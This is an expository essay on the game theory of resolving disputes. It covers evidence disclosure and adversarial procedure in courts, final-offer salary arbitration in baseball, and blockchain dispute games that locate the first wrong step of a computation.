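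Uncertainty about what evidence exists is a more serious problem. In *Implementation with Uncertain Evidence*, Banerjee and Chen (2022) consider a plaintiff whose losses are low, medium or high. Both parties know the losses, but the defendant does not know what evidence the plaintiff has. A certain document rules out low losses. The plaintiff has it 60% of the time if the losses are medium and 40% if they are high.

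The court cannot use the difference in odds, because a plaintiff with medium losses can claim high losses and, when it has the document, show it only two times in three. The document then appears 40% of the time, as it would if the losses were high. Banerjee and Chen call this a perfect deception. They prove that if a perfect deception exists and no evidence can refute the false claim, no procedure can give the two states different awards and still work whatever the parties' preferences.

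A small change in the evidence can remove the problem. If high losses sometimes produce an extra document that medium losses never produce, a plaintiff with medium losses can no longer copy the pattern exactly. The court can then tell medium losses from high ones, even if the extra document is rare.

A rare document can help in a single case, even though the plaintiff will usually not have it, if the defendant can bet on what the plaintiff will show. Banerjee and Chen compare this to a person who knows that a deck is missing one black card. She can back up her claim by accepting a bet that pays her 99 cents if the next card is red and costs her a dollar if it is black. With a full deck she would lose half a cent on average, but with the card missing she gains about 1.5 cents. A defendant who knows that the losses are only medium can profit from a similar bet against a plaintiff who claims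 that they are high.

### A sceptical judge

So far, the judge has used fines to get evidence out of the parties, but scepticism can sometimes make them disclose it too. *Adversary Inferences* (Easterbrook, 1996) illustrates this with a car sale. A seller says truthfully that a car gets at least 35 miles to the gallon. A sceptical buyer concludes that it gets exactly 35, because the seller would have mentioned 36. If the seller says nothing about the bumpers, the buyer assumes that they are the weakest the law allows. The seller therefore gains nothing by staying silent about any feature that is better than the worst.

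Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, find that one interested party may be enough if the decision-maker reasons strategically and knows both what matters and what the party wants. If the decision-maker lacks this knowledge, competition between parties does not generally make up for it, but it does help when their interests conflict strongly enough, because one side wants to reveal whatever the other would like to hide. In the parts lawsuit, a judge who knew nothing about factories could rely on the buyer to bring the snapped part.

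Easterbrook, a federal appeals judge, doubts that scepticism works well in American courts. It requires a listener who can check statements, punish lies, and decide correctly once all the information is disclosed. The listener must also know the speaker's bias, what information matters, and what the speaker knows. He argues that jurors and judges meet none of these conditions. Adding a second lawyer helps only a little, because neither side knows what the other has, and the law forbids some sound inferences, such as treating a criminal defendant's silence as a sign of guilt. He recommends more expert jurors, specialised courts and steeper penalties for fraud.

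*Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* shows that the sceptical argument fails if the listener is unsure whether the speaker knows the facts. A supplier that shows no test results may be hiding bad ones or may never have tested the parts.

### Two advocates or one investigator

A court can appoint a neutral investigator to look for evidence, as inquisitorial systems do, or leave the search to the parties. In *Advocates*, Dewatripont and Tirole (1999) argue that partisans can be easier to motivate than a neutral investigator, even though the investigator has no reason to favour either side.

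Suppose the judge starts from a moderate penalty. Evidence against the supplier would raise it, and evidence in the supplier's favour would lower it. If both kinds turn up, or neither does, the penalty stays the same. Looking for either kind costs $1,000 of effort that the judge cannot observe, and succeeds 40% of the time. The judge can base pay only on the verdict.

A neutral investigator needs a bonus for changing the penalty, since a bonus for leaving it alone would reward doing nothing. But evidence from a second search can cancel out evidence from the first, leaving the penalty unchanged. One search changes the penalty 40% of the time, and two searches change it only 48% of the time. The bonus has to be $12,500 to make the second search worth its $1,000 cost, so the investigator earns $6,000 on average for $2,000 worth of effort. If each search succeeded at least half the time, no bonus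 would make the second search worthwhile. An investigator who found both kinds of evidence would also be tempted to hide one of them to get the bonus.

Now suppose the judge hires one advocate for each side and pays each a bonus if the penalty moves in that side's favour. Each advocate earns the bonus 24% of the time, so a bonus of about $4,167 covers the effort, and the two together cost $2,000 on average. *Partisan Advocates* finds that partisans are still cheaper than impartial agents when pay can also depend on the information they provide. AI debate divides the work in the same way, with two models arguing before a weaker judge.

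The saving depends on someone controlling what the advocates earn. In a real lawsuit the parties pay their own lawyers, and what they spend depends on what they stand to win. Each side may spend heavily to offset the other's spending, or to make weak evidence look strong. Hearing the second side makes the verdict more accurate, but it can double the money spent on misleading the court.

Unequal resources make this worse. *Information Gatekeepers*, by Brocas, Carrillo and Palfrey, models two opponents who pay for public information that may sway a decision-maker. If information becomes more expensive for one opponent, that opponent gathers less and the other gathers more. Subjects in their laboratory experiment behaved much as the model predicts, with mistakes in about 15% of decisions. A small buyer suing a large supplier should therefore expect to face more evidence from the supplier than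 a rich buyer would.

Advocates also suppress evidence that would hurt their own side. *Evidence Production in Adversarial vs. Inquisitorial Regimes* (Kobayashi and Froeb, 2000) models an adversarial court as comparing each side's most favourable piece of evidence, and a neutral investigator as averaging the whole sample. The parties have better information but the investigator has no bias, and neither system is always more accurate.

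Shin (1998), in *Adversarial and Inquisitorial Procedures in Arbitration*, compares relying on the parties for evidence with having an arbitrator investigate alone, where the arbitrator is on average as well informed as the parties. The adversarial procedure does strictly better in his model because the arbitrator can choose who bears the burden of proof, and so learns something when a party presents no evidence.

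For example, suppose the parts are equally likely to be sound or defective. The supplier can prove the truth 90% of the time and the buyer 30% of the time, but each shows its proof only if the proof helps its own case. If the parts are sound, both stay silent 10% of the time. If they are defective, both stay silent 70% of the time. Silence therefore points to defective parts, and an arbitrator who then rules against the supplier is wrong in 5% of all cases. An arbitrator who investigates alone and finds proof 60% of the time, the average of the two parties, has to guess in the other 40% and is wrong in 20% of all cases. In this example the benefit comes from knowing which party is better informed. If each party could prove the truth 60% of the time, silence would favour neither side and the error rate would be 20% under both procedures.

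Fluet and Lanzi (2026), in *Adversarial disclosure with cross-examination*, find that cross-examination, which is meant to expose a party that hides evidence, can make decisions worse. In their model, the parties spend resources searching for evidence and can withhold what they find, but cannot forge it. A cross-examiner tries to convince the judge that a witness is holding something back, and picks questions that sometimes make an honest witness look dishonest. When only the plaintiff has access to evidence, cross-examination doesn't change the overall chance of a mistaken verdict for a given amount of evidence, but some mistakes that would have hurt the defendant are replaced by mistakes that hurt the plaintiff. The plaintiff is then less likely to win with the evidence it finds, so it searches less, and verdicts become less accurate.

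Letting the plaintiff's own lawyer question the witness again undoes some of the harm from cross-examination. It restores the credibility of more honest witnesses than dishonest ones, so the judge makes fewer mistakes with the same evidence. The plaintiff still searches less for evidence than it would without any cross-examination. Whether the court gains overall depends on how much the questioning reveals and how much evidence the court loses because the plaintiff searches less.

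## Baseball salary arbitration: choosing between two final offers

A baseball player's statistics and the salaries of similar players are public, but he and his team may still draw very different conclusions about what he should earn. In conventional arbitration, the arbitrator listens to both sides and can award any amount. The usual complaint is that arbitrators split the difference. If they do, a player who hopes for $25 million from a team that offers $19 million should ask for $31 million. The team should lower its offer for the same reason, and any concession either side makes during negotiations will count against it later. Economists call this the chilling effect of arbitration on bargaining.

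*Is compulsory arbitration compatible with bargaining?* (Stevens, 1966) proposed a remedy now known as final-offer arbitration. Each side submits one figure, and the arbitrator must choose one of the two. An extreme demand is risky because it may lead the arbitrator to choose the other side's figure. Major League Baseball has used the method since the 1970s. *An Experimental Comparison of Conventional and Final Offer Arbitration* (Dorobiala, Pecorino and Van Boening, 2024) notes that American law has also applied it to out-of-network medical bills since 2022.

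In February 2026, the pitcher Tarik Skubal took the Detroit Tigers to a hearing. He had filed for $32 million and the team for $19 million, the largest gap in the system's history according to CBS Sports' *Tarik Skubal wins arbitration case vs. Tigers, sets MLB record* (2026). His agent compared him with Blake Snell, whose contract with the Los Angeles Dodgers averages $36.4 million a year. Click2Houston's *Tarik Skubal wins salary arbitration case, will be paid record $32 million* (2026) explains that the rules allowed that comparison because Skubal was within a year of being free to change teams. The three arbitrators chose $32 million the next day.

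Economists usually assume that arbitrators form their own view of a fair award and pick the offer closer to it. Farber and Bazerman (1986), in *The General Basis of Arbitrator Behavior*, found strong support for this in practicing arbitrators' decisions on 25 hypothetical cases. On that assumption, Skubal won because the panel thought a fair salary was above $25.5 million, the midpoint of the two offers.

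The complaint about conventional arbitration is partly right. *Arbitrator Decision Making* found that both the facts and the offers influence awards, and that arbitrators rely more on the facts when the offers are far apart. Even a small influence from the offers rewards exaggeration. If an arbitrator gives the average of the two offers a weight of 20% and the facts a weight of 80%, a player who asks for $1 million more receives $100,000 more.

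### How far to exaggerate

Farber (1980), in *An Analysis of Final-Offer Arbitration*, and Brams and Merrill (1983), in *Equilibrium Strategies for Final-Offer Arbitration*, worked out what offer each side should file. Suppose the player and the team don't know what salary the arbitrator considers fair, but they agree on how likely each possibility is. Suppose also that both are risk-neutral, caring only about the average award.

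The team files a and the player files b. The arbitrator chooses the team's figure if the fair salary is below the midpoint, m = (a + b)/2. Write F(m) for the probability of this and f(m) for the probability density at m, which measures how likely the fair salary is to be very close to m. The average award is

aF(m) + b(1 − F(m)).

Suppose the player raises his demand by a dollar. He gains a dollar if he wins, which is worth 1 − F(m) on average. But the midpoint rises by 50 cents, so his chance of winning falls by about f(m)/2, and losing costs him b − a. At his best demand, the gain and the loss are equal:

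1 − F(m) = (b − a)f(m)/2.

The team faces the same trade-off in reverse. If it offers a dollar less, it saves a dollar when it wins but wins less often, so its best offer satisfies

F(m) = (b − a)f(m)/2.

The right-hand sides are identical, so F(m) = 1 − F(m) = 1/2. The midpoint is therefore the median of the parties' belief, the salary they think is equally likely to be too high or too low. Putting 1/2 into either equation gives the gap between the offers, b − a = 1/f(m), where f(m) is the density at the median.

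If the belief is a normal distribution with mean 100 and standard deviation 10, the density at the median is about 0.04 and the gap is about 25. The team files 87.5 and the player files 112.5. The table shows how the player would do with other demands if the team still filed 87.5.

| Player's demand | Chance of winning | Average award |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 73% | 96.7 |
| 105 | 65% | 98.8 |
| 112.5 | 50% | 100 |
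| 120 | 35% | 99.0 |
| 130 | 19% | 95.6 |

If the arbitrator split the difference instead, a demand of 130 would bring 108.75, and a higher demand would bring more. Final-offer arbitration limits exaggeration but does not make the offers converge. If beliefs about what the arbitrator considers fair follow a normal distribution, the offers are always about 2.5 standard deviations apart. If every figure between 50 and 300 is equally likely, each side files the most extreme figure the arbitrator could consider fair, and the gap is 250.

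The gap also grows with uncertainty, which may be why Skubal's was so large. Few pitchers are comparable to him, since he had just won his league's award for best pitcher two years in a row. If he and the Tigers had followed the formula with a normally distributed belief, its standard deviation would have been about $5.2 million. Fox Sports' *Tigers' Tarik Skubal Wins Salary Arbitration Case, Will Be Paid Record $32M* (2026) mentions a more ordinary case from that winter, in which the pitcher Kyle Bradish asked for $3.55 million and the Baltimore Orioles offered $2.875 million. That gap was 21% of the midpoint, compared with 51% for Skubal.

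*A Comparison of Conventional, Final-Offer, and "Combined" Arbitration for Dispute Resolution* (Dickinson, 2004) reports that laboratory subjects also made final offers about 2.5 standard deviations apart. The match with the formula may be a coincidence, because the subjects made similar offers under rules for which the theory predicts different offers.

One of those rules is combined arbitration, which Brams and Merrill designed in *Binding Versus Final-Offer Arbitration* (1986) to make the offers meet. The arbitrator picks the closer offer if the fair award lies between the two, and otherwise imposes the fair award. A higher demand helps a player only if the fair award lies between the midpoint of the offers and his demand. If both sides believe the fair award is normally distributed, this happens too rarely to make up for the player's lower chance of winning, so both should move to the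 middle. But the offers of Dickinson's subjects stayed about as far apart as in final-offer arbitration, and combined arbitration had the highest dispute rate of any rule he tested.

### The cautious side concedes more

Farber showed that the more risk-averse party makes a more reasonable offer and is more likely to win. In the example above, suppose the player would take 98.4 for certain rather than an even chance of 87.5 or 112.5, and is equally cautious at every salary. The team is still risk-neutral. The equilibrium offers become about 87.3 and 109.7, and the player wins 56% of the time. His average award is 99.8, but the uncertainty makes the hearing worth only 98.6 to him.

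Both sides would therefore prefer any settlement between 98.6 and 99.8 to a hearing. This is how Stevens's rule is supposed to encourage agreement. If neither side minded risk and a hearing cost nothing, they would have no reason to settle.

One side can win more often without arbitrators favoring it. New Jersey used final-offer arbitration for police and firefighters' pay until 1996, when it made conventional arbitration the default, partly because people thought the old rule favored the unions. Kong, Silveira and Tang, in *Risk and Information in Dispute Resolution*, estimate that the unions were more risk-averse than the employers and so made more moderate demands, which arbitrators chose more often. They estimate that this caution raised the average award, but that the risk still left the unions worse off going into arbitration.

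### Whether the rule promotes settlement

Ashenfelter, Currie and colleagues tested Stevens's idea in the laboratory in *An Experimental Comparison of Dispute Rates in Alternative Arbitration Systems* (1990). Pairs of subjects bargained over money, and a computer decided the dispute if they failed to agree. The computer drew its "fair" award from the same distribution under conventional and final-offer arbitration, so the underlying uncertainty was the same. In another treatment, without arbitration, pairs that failed to agree got nothing.

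According to Dorobiala and colleagues' account of the published version, the dispute rate was 10 percentage points lower under conventional arbitration than under final-offer arbitration. Disputes were much rarer when there was no arbitrator. In conventional arbitration, they were also rarer when the award was harder to predict. Stevens therefore seems to have been right that uncertainty encourages settlement, but his final-offer rule may not add much uncertainty. It rules out compromises, but it also rules out awards more extreme than the offers. In the example with risk-neutral parties, switching from conventional to final-offer arbitration raises the standard deviation of the award only from 10 to 12.5.

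One flaw in the experiment was that subjects in the conventional treatment saw 100 of the arbitrator's past awards, while those in the final-offer treatment saw past pairs of offers and which one the arbitrator had chosen. Dickinson points out that the second group may have thought the arbitrator more predictable, which would have made them less afraid of a dispute. In his own experiment, he gave everyone the same kind of list and had 48 pairs bargain over $2 in each of 20 rounds, with five rounds under each of four rules. Conventional arbitration again produced fewer disputes than final-offer arbitration, but the difference was statistically significant in only some of his tests.

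Dickinson blames optimism. In other experiments he ran, the side that wanted a low award expected the arbitrator to favor 466 on average, and the side that wanted a high award expected 524. No settlement can match both expectations, which helps explain why disputes happen. Optimism does less to explain why final-offer arbitration would have more disputes. With the final offers that theory predicts for his experiment, 425 and 575, someone who expects the arbitrator to favor 524 on average would expect about 523 from final-offer arbitration and 524 from conventional arbitration. Optimists would prefer final-offer arbitration only if the offers were further apart than that.

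Kritikos (2005), in *The Impact of Compulsory Arbitration on Bargaining Behavior*, objects to the use of computers as arbitrators. Extreme demands can't sway a computer, so the original chilling effect could not appear in these experiments. Kritikos used human arbitrators instead. About 10% of negotiations failed without arbitration, and that share rose to a third under conventional arbitration but only slightly under final-offer arbitration. The share of pairs that divided the money equally doubled to 80%. This is the best laboratory evidence for Stevens's rule, although salary disputes rarely have a fair award as obvious as an equal split.

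### When one side knows more

In the catalogue dispute, final-offer arbitration might lead the shop to ask for a $30 refund instead of $100, but it would not give either agent a reason to reveal which file the seller sent. Dorobiala and colleagues found in an experiment that it can even make secrecy more profitable.

In the experiment, a claimant has either a weak case, with a fair award between $0.50 and $3.00, or a strong one, with a fair award between $2.50 and $5.00. The claimant knows which it is, but the defendant knows only that one case in three is strong. The defendant makes a single settlement offer. If the claimant refuses it, each side pays $0.75 for a hearing that reveals the facts.

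Under conventional arbitration, a claimant with a weak case expects an award of $1.75, or $1.00 after costs, and should accept any settlement offer above $1.00. Now suppose the two sides use final-offer arbitration and file their figures after negotiations fail. The defendant takes a refusal to settle as a sign of a strong case and files $2.50. A claimant with a weak case can exploit this by refusing to settle and filing $3.00. The arbitrator has to choose one of these figures, even though the fair award is probably much lower. The claimant expects $1.80 after costs, so the defendant has to offer 80 cents more to settle than under conventional arbitration.

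The researchers ran 1,530 negotiations with 204 students. The dispute rate was 41% under conventional arbitration and 56% under final-offer arbitration when negotiations came before filing. In that final-offer setup, 35% of settlement offers were too low for even a weak claimant to accept, compared with 5% under conventional arbitration. Many defendants apparently did not realize how much the claimant could gain by refusing.

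When the parties filed first and negotiated afterwards, the dispute rate fell to 37%, not significantly different from the rate under conventional arbitration. The earlier computer-arbitrated experiments had tested only negotiation before filing, so they may have understated how well Stevens's rule can work. The American Arbitration Association's default rules have the parties exchange figures two weeks before the hearing, which leaves time to settle. Baseball also leaves a few weeks between filing and the hearing, but the Tigers refuse to negotiate one-year contracts after the filing deadline. The experiment suggests that this policy could cause more hearings, though secrecy matters less in baseball because most of the relevant information is public.

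The arbitrator can also learn about the facts from the parties' offers, as Gibbons (1988) showed in theory in *Learning in Equilibrium Models of Arbitration*. Under final-offer arbitration, an exaggerated offer is more likely to lose, so a party's offer is better evidence of what it expects. Kong and colleagues estimated the size of this effect by fitting a model to New Jersey's final-offer cases from 1978 to 1995, then simulating what the parties in cases from 1996 to 2000 would have filed under final-offer arbitration. The gap between the two sides' offers was more than twice as large under conventional arbitration, and the information in the offers was less than half as precise.

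Even so, conventional awards came closer to the ideal wage under New Jersey law, as far as the model can estimate it. If the two offers are 87.5 and 112.5, an arbitrator who learns from them that 100 is fair must still award one of them under final-offer arbitration. In New Jersey, the freedom to choose a figure in between improved awards more than the extra information did.

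## Blockchain dispute games: finding the first wrong step of a computation

A salary arbitrator has to use judgment because nobody can calculate what a pitcher should earn. Some disputes have an answer that a computer can calculate, but the calculation is too long for the adjudicator to repeat. Suppose a small company pays two cloud providers to run the same program, which takes about a trillion steps, and gets two different results. The company has only a laptop, so it can't run the program itself.

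In *Practical delegation of computation using multiple servers*, Canetti, Riva and Rothblum (2011) showed how the laptop can still find the right result if at least one provider is honest. They built a prototype for Windows programs and tried it on commercial cloud servers. Their later journal article, *Refereed delegation of computation*, named the method after the laptop's role as referee.

### Halving the disagreement

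A running program's state is everything in its memory at a given moment. The method requires a deterministic program, meaning each state leads to exactly one next state. States can be very large, so the providers send hashes of them instead. A hash is a short fingerprint of some data, often 32 bytes long. The same data always gives the same hash, and nobody can feasibly find two different states with the same hash. Sending a hash therefore commits a provider to a state without revealing it.

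The procedure has four steps:

1. Both providers send the hash of their final state. If the hashes match, the referee accepts the result.
2. If they differ, the referee asks both for the hash of the state halfway through. If those match, the providers first diverged in the second half. If not, they diverged in the first half.
3. The referee halves the disputed stretch again and again until it contains a single step. The providers now agree on the state before that step and disagree on the state after it.
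4. The referee gets the data that the step uses, runs the step, and rejects the provider whose answer was wrong.

For example, suppose the program has eight steps and the providers disagree about the final state. They agree about the state after step 4, disagree after step 6 and agree after step 5, so the referee has to run only step 6. This search takes three halvings because 8 is 2³. A computation of 2⁴⁰ steps, or about 1.1 trillion, needs 40 halvings.

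The referee doesn't need the whole memory to run the last step. The providers compute each state's hash with a Merkle tree, hashing every word of memory and then repeatedly hashing the results in pairs until one hash is left. To prove that a word belongs to the state, a provider shows the word and one neighboring hash from each level of the tree. For a memory of about a billion words, that is 30 hashes, or less than a kilobyte.

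One honest provider is enough because all its answers are true. When the search ends, the liar and the honest provider agree on the state before the disputed step, which must therefore be correct, but disagree on the state after it. Running the step proves the liar wrong. Giving true hashes for a while only changes which step exposes the liar. The same argument works against a hundred liars, whereas they would win a majority vote. If every provider lies, though, the referee may accept a false result.

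In a dispute game, the disputed step is always available as evidence, and the referee can check it without knowing what the parties want. The judge in the lawsuit over defective parts had to use fines to draw out hard evidence, and some facts left none.

### Bonds and a week's wait

A blockchain such as Ethereum can do very little computation as a referee, because many computers repeat every calculation and each step is expensive. An optimistic rollup runs transactions elsewhere and uses the main blockchain to record them and settle disputes. On Arbitrum One, one of the largest rollups, somebody posts a claim about the rollup's new state roughly once an hour and backs it with a bond. If nobody challenges the claim within about a week, it becomes final and users can withdraw money that depends on it. If somebody posts a rival claim, a smart contract on Ethereum referees the dispute, and the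 losing side forfeits its bond.

The challenge window has to be long because an attacker may be able to keep other people's moves off the blockchain for a time. According to Arbitrum's documentation, this could last at most seven days before the people who run Ethereum stepped in. Each side also has a chess clock that runs during its turns, so neither can stall forever. *Economic Censorship Games in Fraud Proofs* (2025) estimates that an honest party needs at most about 60 moves in a week that has about 50,000 Ethereum blocks, and that an attacker could steal around $10 billion in assets with a false claim.

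An honest party also needs correct software. *Specular* (Ye, Misra and colleagues, 2022) points out that the referees for Arbitrum and Optimism, another large rollup, enforce the output of one particular compiled program. If that program has a bug, honest participants who run it will all reach the same wrong result and nobody will object. Its alternative lets people use independently written programs, so only one has to be right. The referee's code can have bugs too. In *A Secure Sequencer and Data Availability Committee for Rollups*, Capretto, Ceresa and colleagues (2025) used a computer proof checker to verify that an honest player always wins the dispute games they designed, but they knew of no such proof for the more complicated games that rollups use.

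### One attacker with many accounts

The cloud customer knows who its providers are, but in a rollup dispute open to everyone, one person can appear under hundreds of names (a Sybil attack).

*BoLD* (Alvarez, Arneson and colleagues, 2024) describes a delay attack on Arbitrum's original protocol, in which participants defended their own claims one dispute at a time and dropped out after a single loss. One of the attacker's accounts posts a false claim, and the others post the true one. The first account then disputes the others in turn, and each of the others loses on purpose, as slowly as its clock allows. Honest participants have to wait until the attacker runs out of accounts. An attacker with N accounts can delay withdrawals by roughly 2N challenge windows, so ten accounts could delay them by about 20 weeks. Arbitrum therefore allowed only a short list of approved participants.

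Running all the disputes at once would prevent the delay, but if each of M honest participants has to fight each of N accounts, there are M × N disputes to pay for.

Nehab and Teixeira (2022), in *Permissionless Refereed Tournaments*, solved part of the problem by making each claim cover the entire history of the computation. A claimant puts the hash of every intermediate state into one Merkle tree and posts the hash at the top. Every later answer must come with proof that it belongs to the tree, so somebody who has posted the true history can give only true answers and cannot lose on purpose. Anyone who calculated the same history can defend the claim if another honest participant goes offline, so the honest side needs to post it only once.

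In the tournament, claims meet in pairs and the losers drop out. If there are 1,024 claims, the true one has to win 10 matches instead of 1,023. The drawback is delay, because the attacker can try to block honest moves again in every round, so each round must be long enough to allow for this.

BoLD, which Arbitrum launched on Arbitrum One in February 2025, also uses claims about the whole history but has the honest side fight every false claim at once. A dispute then adds at most a week to the usual week, however many accounts the attacker has. But the honest side needs enough money to answer all the false claims together, so BoLD requires large bonds to make such claims expensive. Posting a claim requires a bond of 3,600 ETH (Ethereum's currency), worth about $7 million at the April 2025 price of $2,000 per ETH. A dispute can cover up to 2^69 steps, too many to hash at once, so the parties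 first find the block of transactions they disagree about, then a stretch of steps inside it, and then the single step. The two finer searches require further bonds of 555 and 79 ETH.

Arbitrum calculates that with these bonds, an attacker has to spend $6.46 for every dollar the defenders spend. An attacker willing to lose $10 billion would therefore force the defenders to put up about $1.5 billion, although they would get it back after winning. Nehab, Coutinho de Paula and Teixeira (2024), in *Dave*, object that an attacker with more than about 6.5 times the defenders' money could win and take everything in the rollup. Arbitrum replies that any number of strangers can pool their money behind the true claim.

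Dave returns to a tournament but makes each round much shorter than a week. A claim drops out only after it has failed too many times for blocked moves to be the reason, so one week's allowance for blocked moves covers the whole dispute rather than a single round. According to its designers, Dave settles any realistic dispute in two to five weeks, and an attacker has to multiply its spending to raise the defenders' costs by a fixed amount.

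Shoup, in *Fraud Proof Protocols*, compares Dave with a simplified BoLD that has only one level of search. Both sides of this debate have an interest in it, since Shoup helped design BoLD and Dave's designers are affiliated with Cartesi, which develops its own rollup technology. Suppose an attacker has a budget T, a false claim requires a bond B, and the defenders pay P in transaction fees to defeat each false claim. The attacker can post T/B claims, so the defenders need

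TP/B + B.

A larger bond means fewer false claims but ties up more of the defenders' own money. The total the defenders need is lowest when the bond B is √(TP), and it is then 2√(TP). If the attacker has a budget of 3 million ETH and fees are 1.3 ETH per claim, the best bond is about 2,000 ETH and the defenders need about 4,000 ETH. Quadrupling the attacker's budget would only double the amount the defenders need.

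| Protocol | Defenders' cost as the attacker's budget grows | Time to settle | Bond for a claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refereed tournament | Rises with a power of the logarithm | Long, since every round allows for blocked moves | Low |
| BoLD as deployed | $1 for each $6.46 the attacker spends | Up to 2 weeks | 3,600 ETH, plus 634 ETH in a dispute |
| BoLD with one level | Rises with the square root | Up to 2 weeks | About 2,000 ETH |
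| Dave | Rises with the logarithm | 2 to 5 weeks | 3 ETH |

Shoup's main objection to Dave is that a 3 ETH bond makes delay too cheap. A single false claim adds 1.75 days even if the attacker doesn't block anyone's moves. If everyone were trying to withdraw at once, the lost interest would be about 200 ETH. In an ordinary week, Shoup puts the loss at 1.4 ETH, which a 3 ETH bond more than covers. Delaying a single withdrawal of 100,000 ETH, a size Arbitrum One sometimes sees, would cause a loss of about 24 ETH. A bond somewhat above 3 ETH therefore looks sufficient most of the time, but the worst case needs one many times larger.

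These calculations all concern attacks that hardly ever happen, as one reader remarked in the discussion below Shoup's comparison, and they may become less relevant as cryptography improves. A validity proof is a short proof that a long computation is correct, and a blockchain can check it directly. Shoup estimated in April 2025 that proving an hour of Arbitrum One's activity would cost no more than about 0.8 ETH. Proving every hour of activity would cost around $14 million a year, but a rollup could require a proof only when somebody challenges a claim. A bond of 0.8 ETH would then cover the cost, and 40 rounds of halving would be unnecessary. The week's wait would remain, because people would still need time to challenge claims.

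### Why nobody may be checking

All these protocols need at least one honest person to check each claim by repeating the computation, but that person earns nothing if the claim is true. Researchers call this the verifier's dilemma. According to *Shades of Finality and Layer 2 Scaling* (2022), the cheapest option when cheating seems unlikely is to assume that somebody else has checked.

Suppose one proposer posts a claim and one checker can check it. The proposer gains G from a false claim if nobody checks it and loses S if the checker catches it. Checking costs the checker c, and catching a false claim pays R, which is more than c. If the checker always checked, the proposer would never cheat, so the checker would save money by not checking. If the checker never checked, the proposer would always cheat, so checking would be profitable. In the only equilibrium, the proposer randomizes whether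 to cheat and the checker randomizes whether to check.

Let x be the chance that a claim is false. Checking gains xR − c on average. If this were positive the checker would always check, and if it were negative the checker never would, so it must be zero:

x = c/R.

Let y be the chance that the checker checks. A false claim gains the proposer (1 − y)G − yS on average, which must also be zero:

y = G/(G + S).

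The penalty S does not appear in the first formula, so raising it alone leaves cheating as common as before. It also leads checkers to examine fewer claims. Suppose checking costs $10, catching a false claim pays $1,000, and both the gain from cheating and the penalty are $1,000. Then 1% of claims are false and the checker examines half of all claims, so 0.5% of all claims are false and go through. If the penalty rises to $9,000, 1% of claims are still false, but the checker examines only 10% of claims, so the share that are false and go through rises to 0.9%.

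Adding checkers doesn't help either if they share one reward. With ten checkers and the original $1,000 penalty, the chance that at least one of them checks is still 50%, because that is the chance at which the proposer is indifferent between honest and false claims. Since each checker now expects to share the reward, checking is worthwhile only if false claims are more common, and their rate rises from 1% to about 1.3%.

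The obvious remedy is to pay checkers out of the penalty, so that R grows with S. If the checker receives half the penalty, raising it from $1,000 to $9,000 reduces the share of false claims from 2% to about 0.2%. Most rollup teams say they give a successful challenger most or all of the proposer's deposit.

### Winning a challenge against oneself

A dishonest proposer may be able to collect that reward. Lee (2025), in *Hollow Victory*, considers a rollup in which the first challenger to finish a dispute takes the reward. Suppose the proposer's deposit is 100 ETH and the reward is 90% of it. The proposer posts a false claim, and an honest challenger starts a dispute. The proposer then starts another dispute from a second account and quickly loses to that account. The second account collects 90 ETH, so the proposer loses 10 ETH instead of 100, and the honest challenger gets nothing.

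A proposer without a second account can sell the victory instead. The proposer holds an auction among the challengers and promises to lose to the winner first. Since the prize is worth almost the same to all of them, competition pushes the bids close to its full value. If the deposit is D, the reward is a share α of it, and n bidders' valuations are spread evenly over a range μ, the proposer loses on average

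(1 − α)D + 2μ/(n + 1).

With nine bidders and a range of 1 ETH, the proposer loses 10.2 ETH. With 99 bidders the loss is 10.02 ETH, so the proposer benefits from having more people ready to challenge. With nine bidders, the winner keeps an average of 0.1 ETH before paying the costs of taking part. Lee's condition for joining the auction compares those costs with the winner's gain. But a bidder who doesn't yet know who will win can expect only a ninth of that gain, so fewer people should join than the condition implies.

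The false claim still fails in both cases, but the maneuver reduces S to about 10 ETH and R to almost nothing. With those values, the checking formulas predict far more false claims. Lee suggests holding the reward in escrow until every dispute over the claim has ended, or having challengers commit to their challenges in secret so that the proposer can't respond to them.

Lee, Nguyen and Lee (2025), in *(Im)possibility of Incentive Design for Challenge-based Blockchain Protocols*, conclude that the problem comes from paying a single winner. If the proposer sells priority, an accomplice can always outbid honest challengers, because the payment stays between the accomplice and the proposer. If the companies that assemble Ethereum's blocks sell it, honest challengers spend their profit on bids. A random draw is fair, but the reward must cover the checking costs of everyone who enters.

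One proposal is to share the reward equally among all successful challengers and destroy the rest of the deposit. Suppose the deposit is 100 ETH and there are 20 challengers with costs of up to 1 ETH each, eight of whom work for the proposer. The payout must be at least 20 ETH to cover honest challengers' costs, and at most 75 ETH to ensure that the proposer's group loses at least 70 ETH if it commits fraud. With a payout of 50 ETH, each challenger gets 2.5 ETH, so the group recovers 20 ETH and loses 80 ETH.

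This assumes that the proposer controls fewer than half of the challengers. If accounts are cheap, the proposer could add 60 more and reduce each share to about 0.6 ETH, which might not cover an honest challenger's costs. The destroyed 50 ETH is the only part of the penalty that the proposer can't recover through extra accounts.

Arbitrum has gone further and pays defenders only 1% of the bonds it confiscates. The rest goes to a treasury that its token holders control. Arbitrum's *BoLD FAQ* explains that with a larger reward, an attacker could sometimes profit by posting the honest side's bonds too. Each defender's share is proportional to the money it put up, so a defender gains nothing by splitting that money among many accounts.

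Even 1% may be enough to make checking worthwhile on a rollup of this size. One percent of a 3,600 ETH bond is 36 ETH, or $72,000 at $2,000 per ETH. If checking an hourly claim costs $1, the formula predicts one false claim in 72,000, or about one every eight years. With $10 billion to steal and a $7.2 million bond to lose, a false claim would pay unless the chance of a check were at least 99.93%. The predicted rate of false claims is optimistic, since only a defender who puts up all the challenge bonds gets the whole 36 ETH. But people with money in the rollup also have their own reasons to check. On a small rollup with modest bonds, the reward would be smaller and people would have less reason of their own to check.

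### Paying for checks when nobody cheats

Checkers who are paid only for catching fraud earn nothing when there is none. Truebit, an early protocol for outsourcing blockchain computations, deals with this by randomly requiring solvers to submit a wrong answer, without penalty, and paying a jackpot to anyone who catches it. If a fraction f of answers are forced errors, the jackpot is J, and checking a task costs c, then checking is profitable whenever fJ is greater than c, even if nobody ever cheats. With one forced error per 1,000 tasks and a checking cost of $10, the jackpot has to be more than $10,000. A single checker will then always check, which makes cheating unprofitable.

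Users have to fund at least $10 of jackpot per task, so they in effect pay for one extra run of each computation. Truebit also had to stop people from claiming the jackpot under several names. When k accounts catch the same error, each receives J/2^(k − 1), where J is the full jackpot. One account gets J, two get J/2 each, and three get J/4 each, so nobody gains by adding accounts. But the jackpot has to double with each additional independent checker if all of them are to break even, which limits the scheme to a few checkers.

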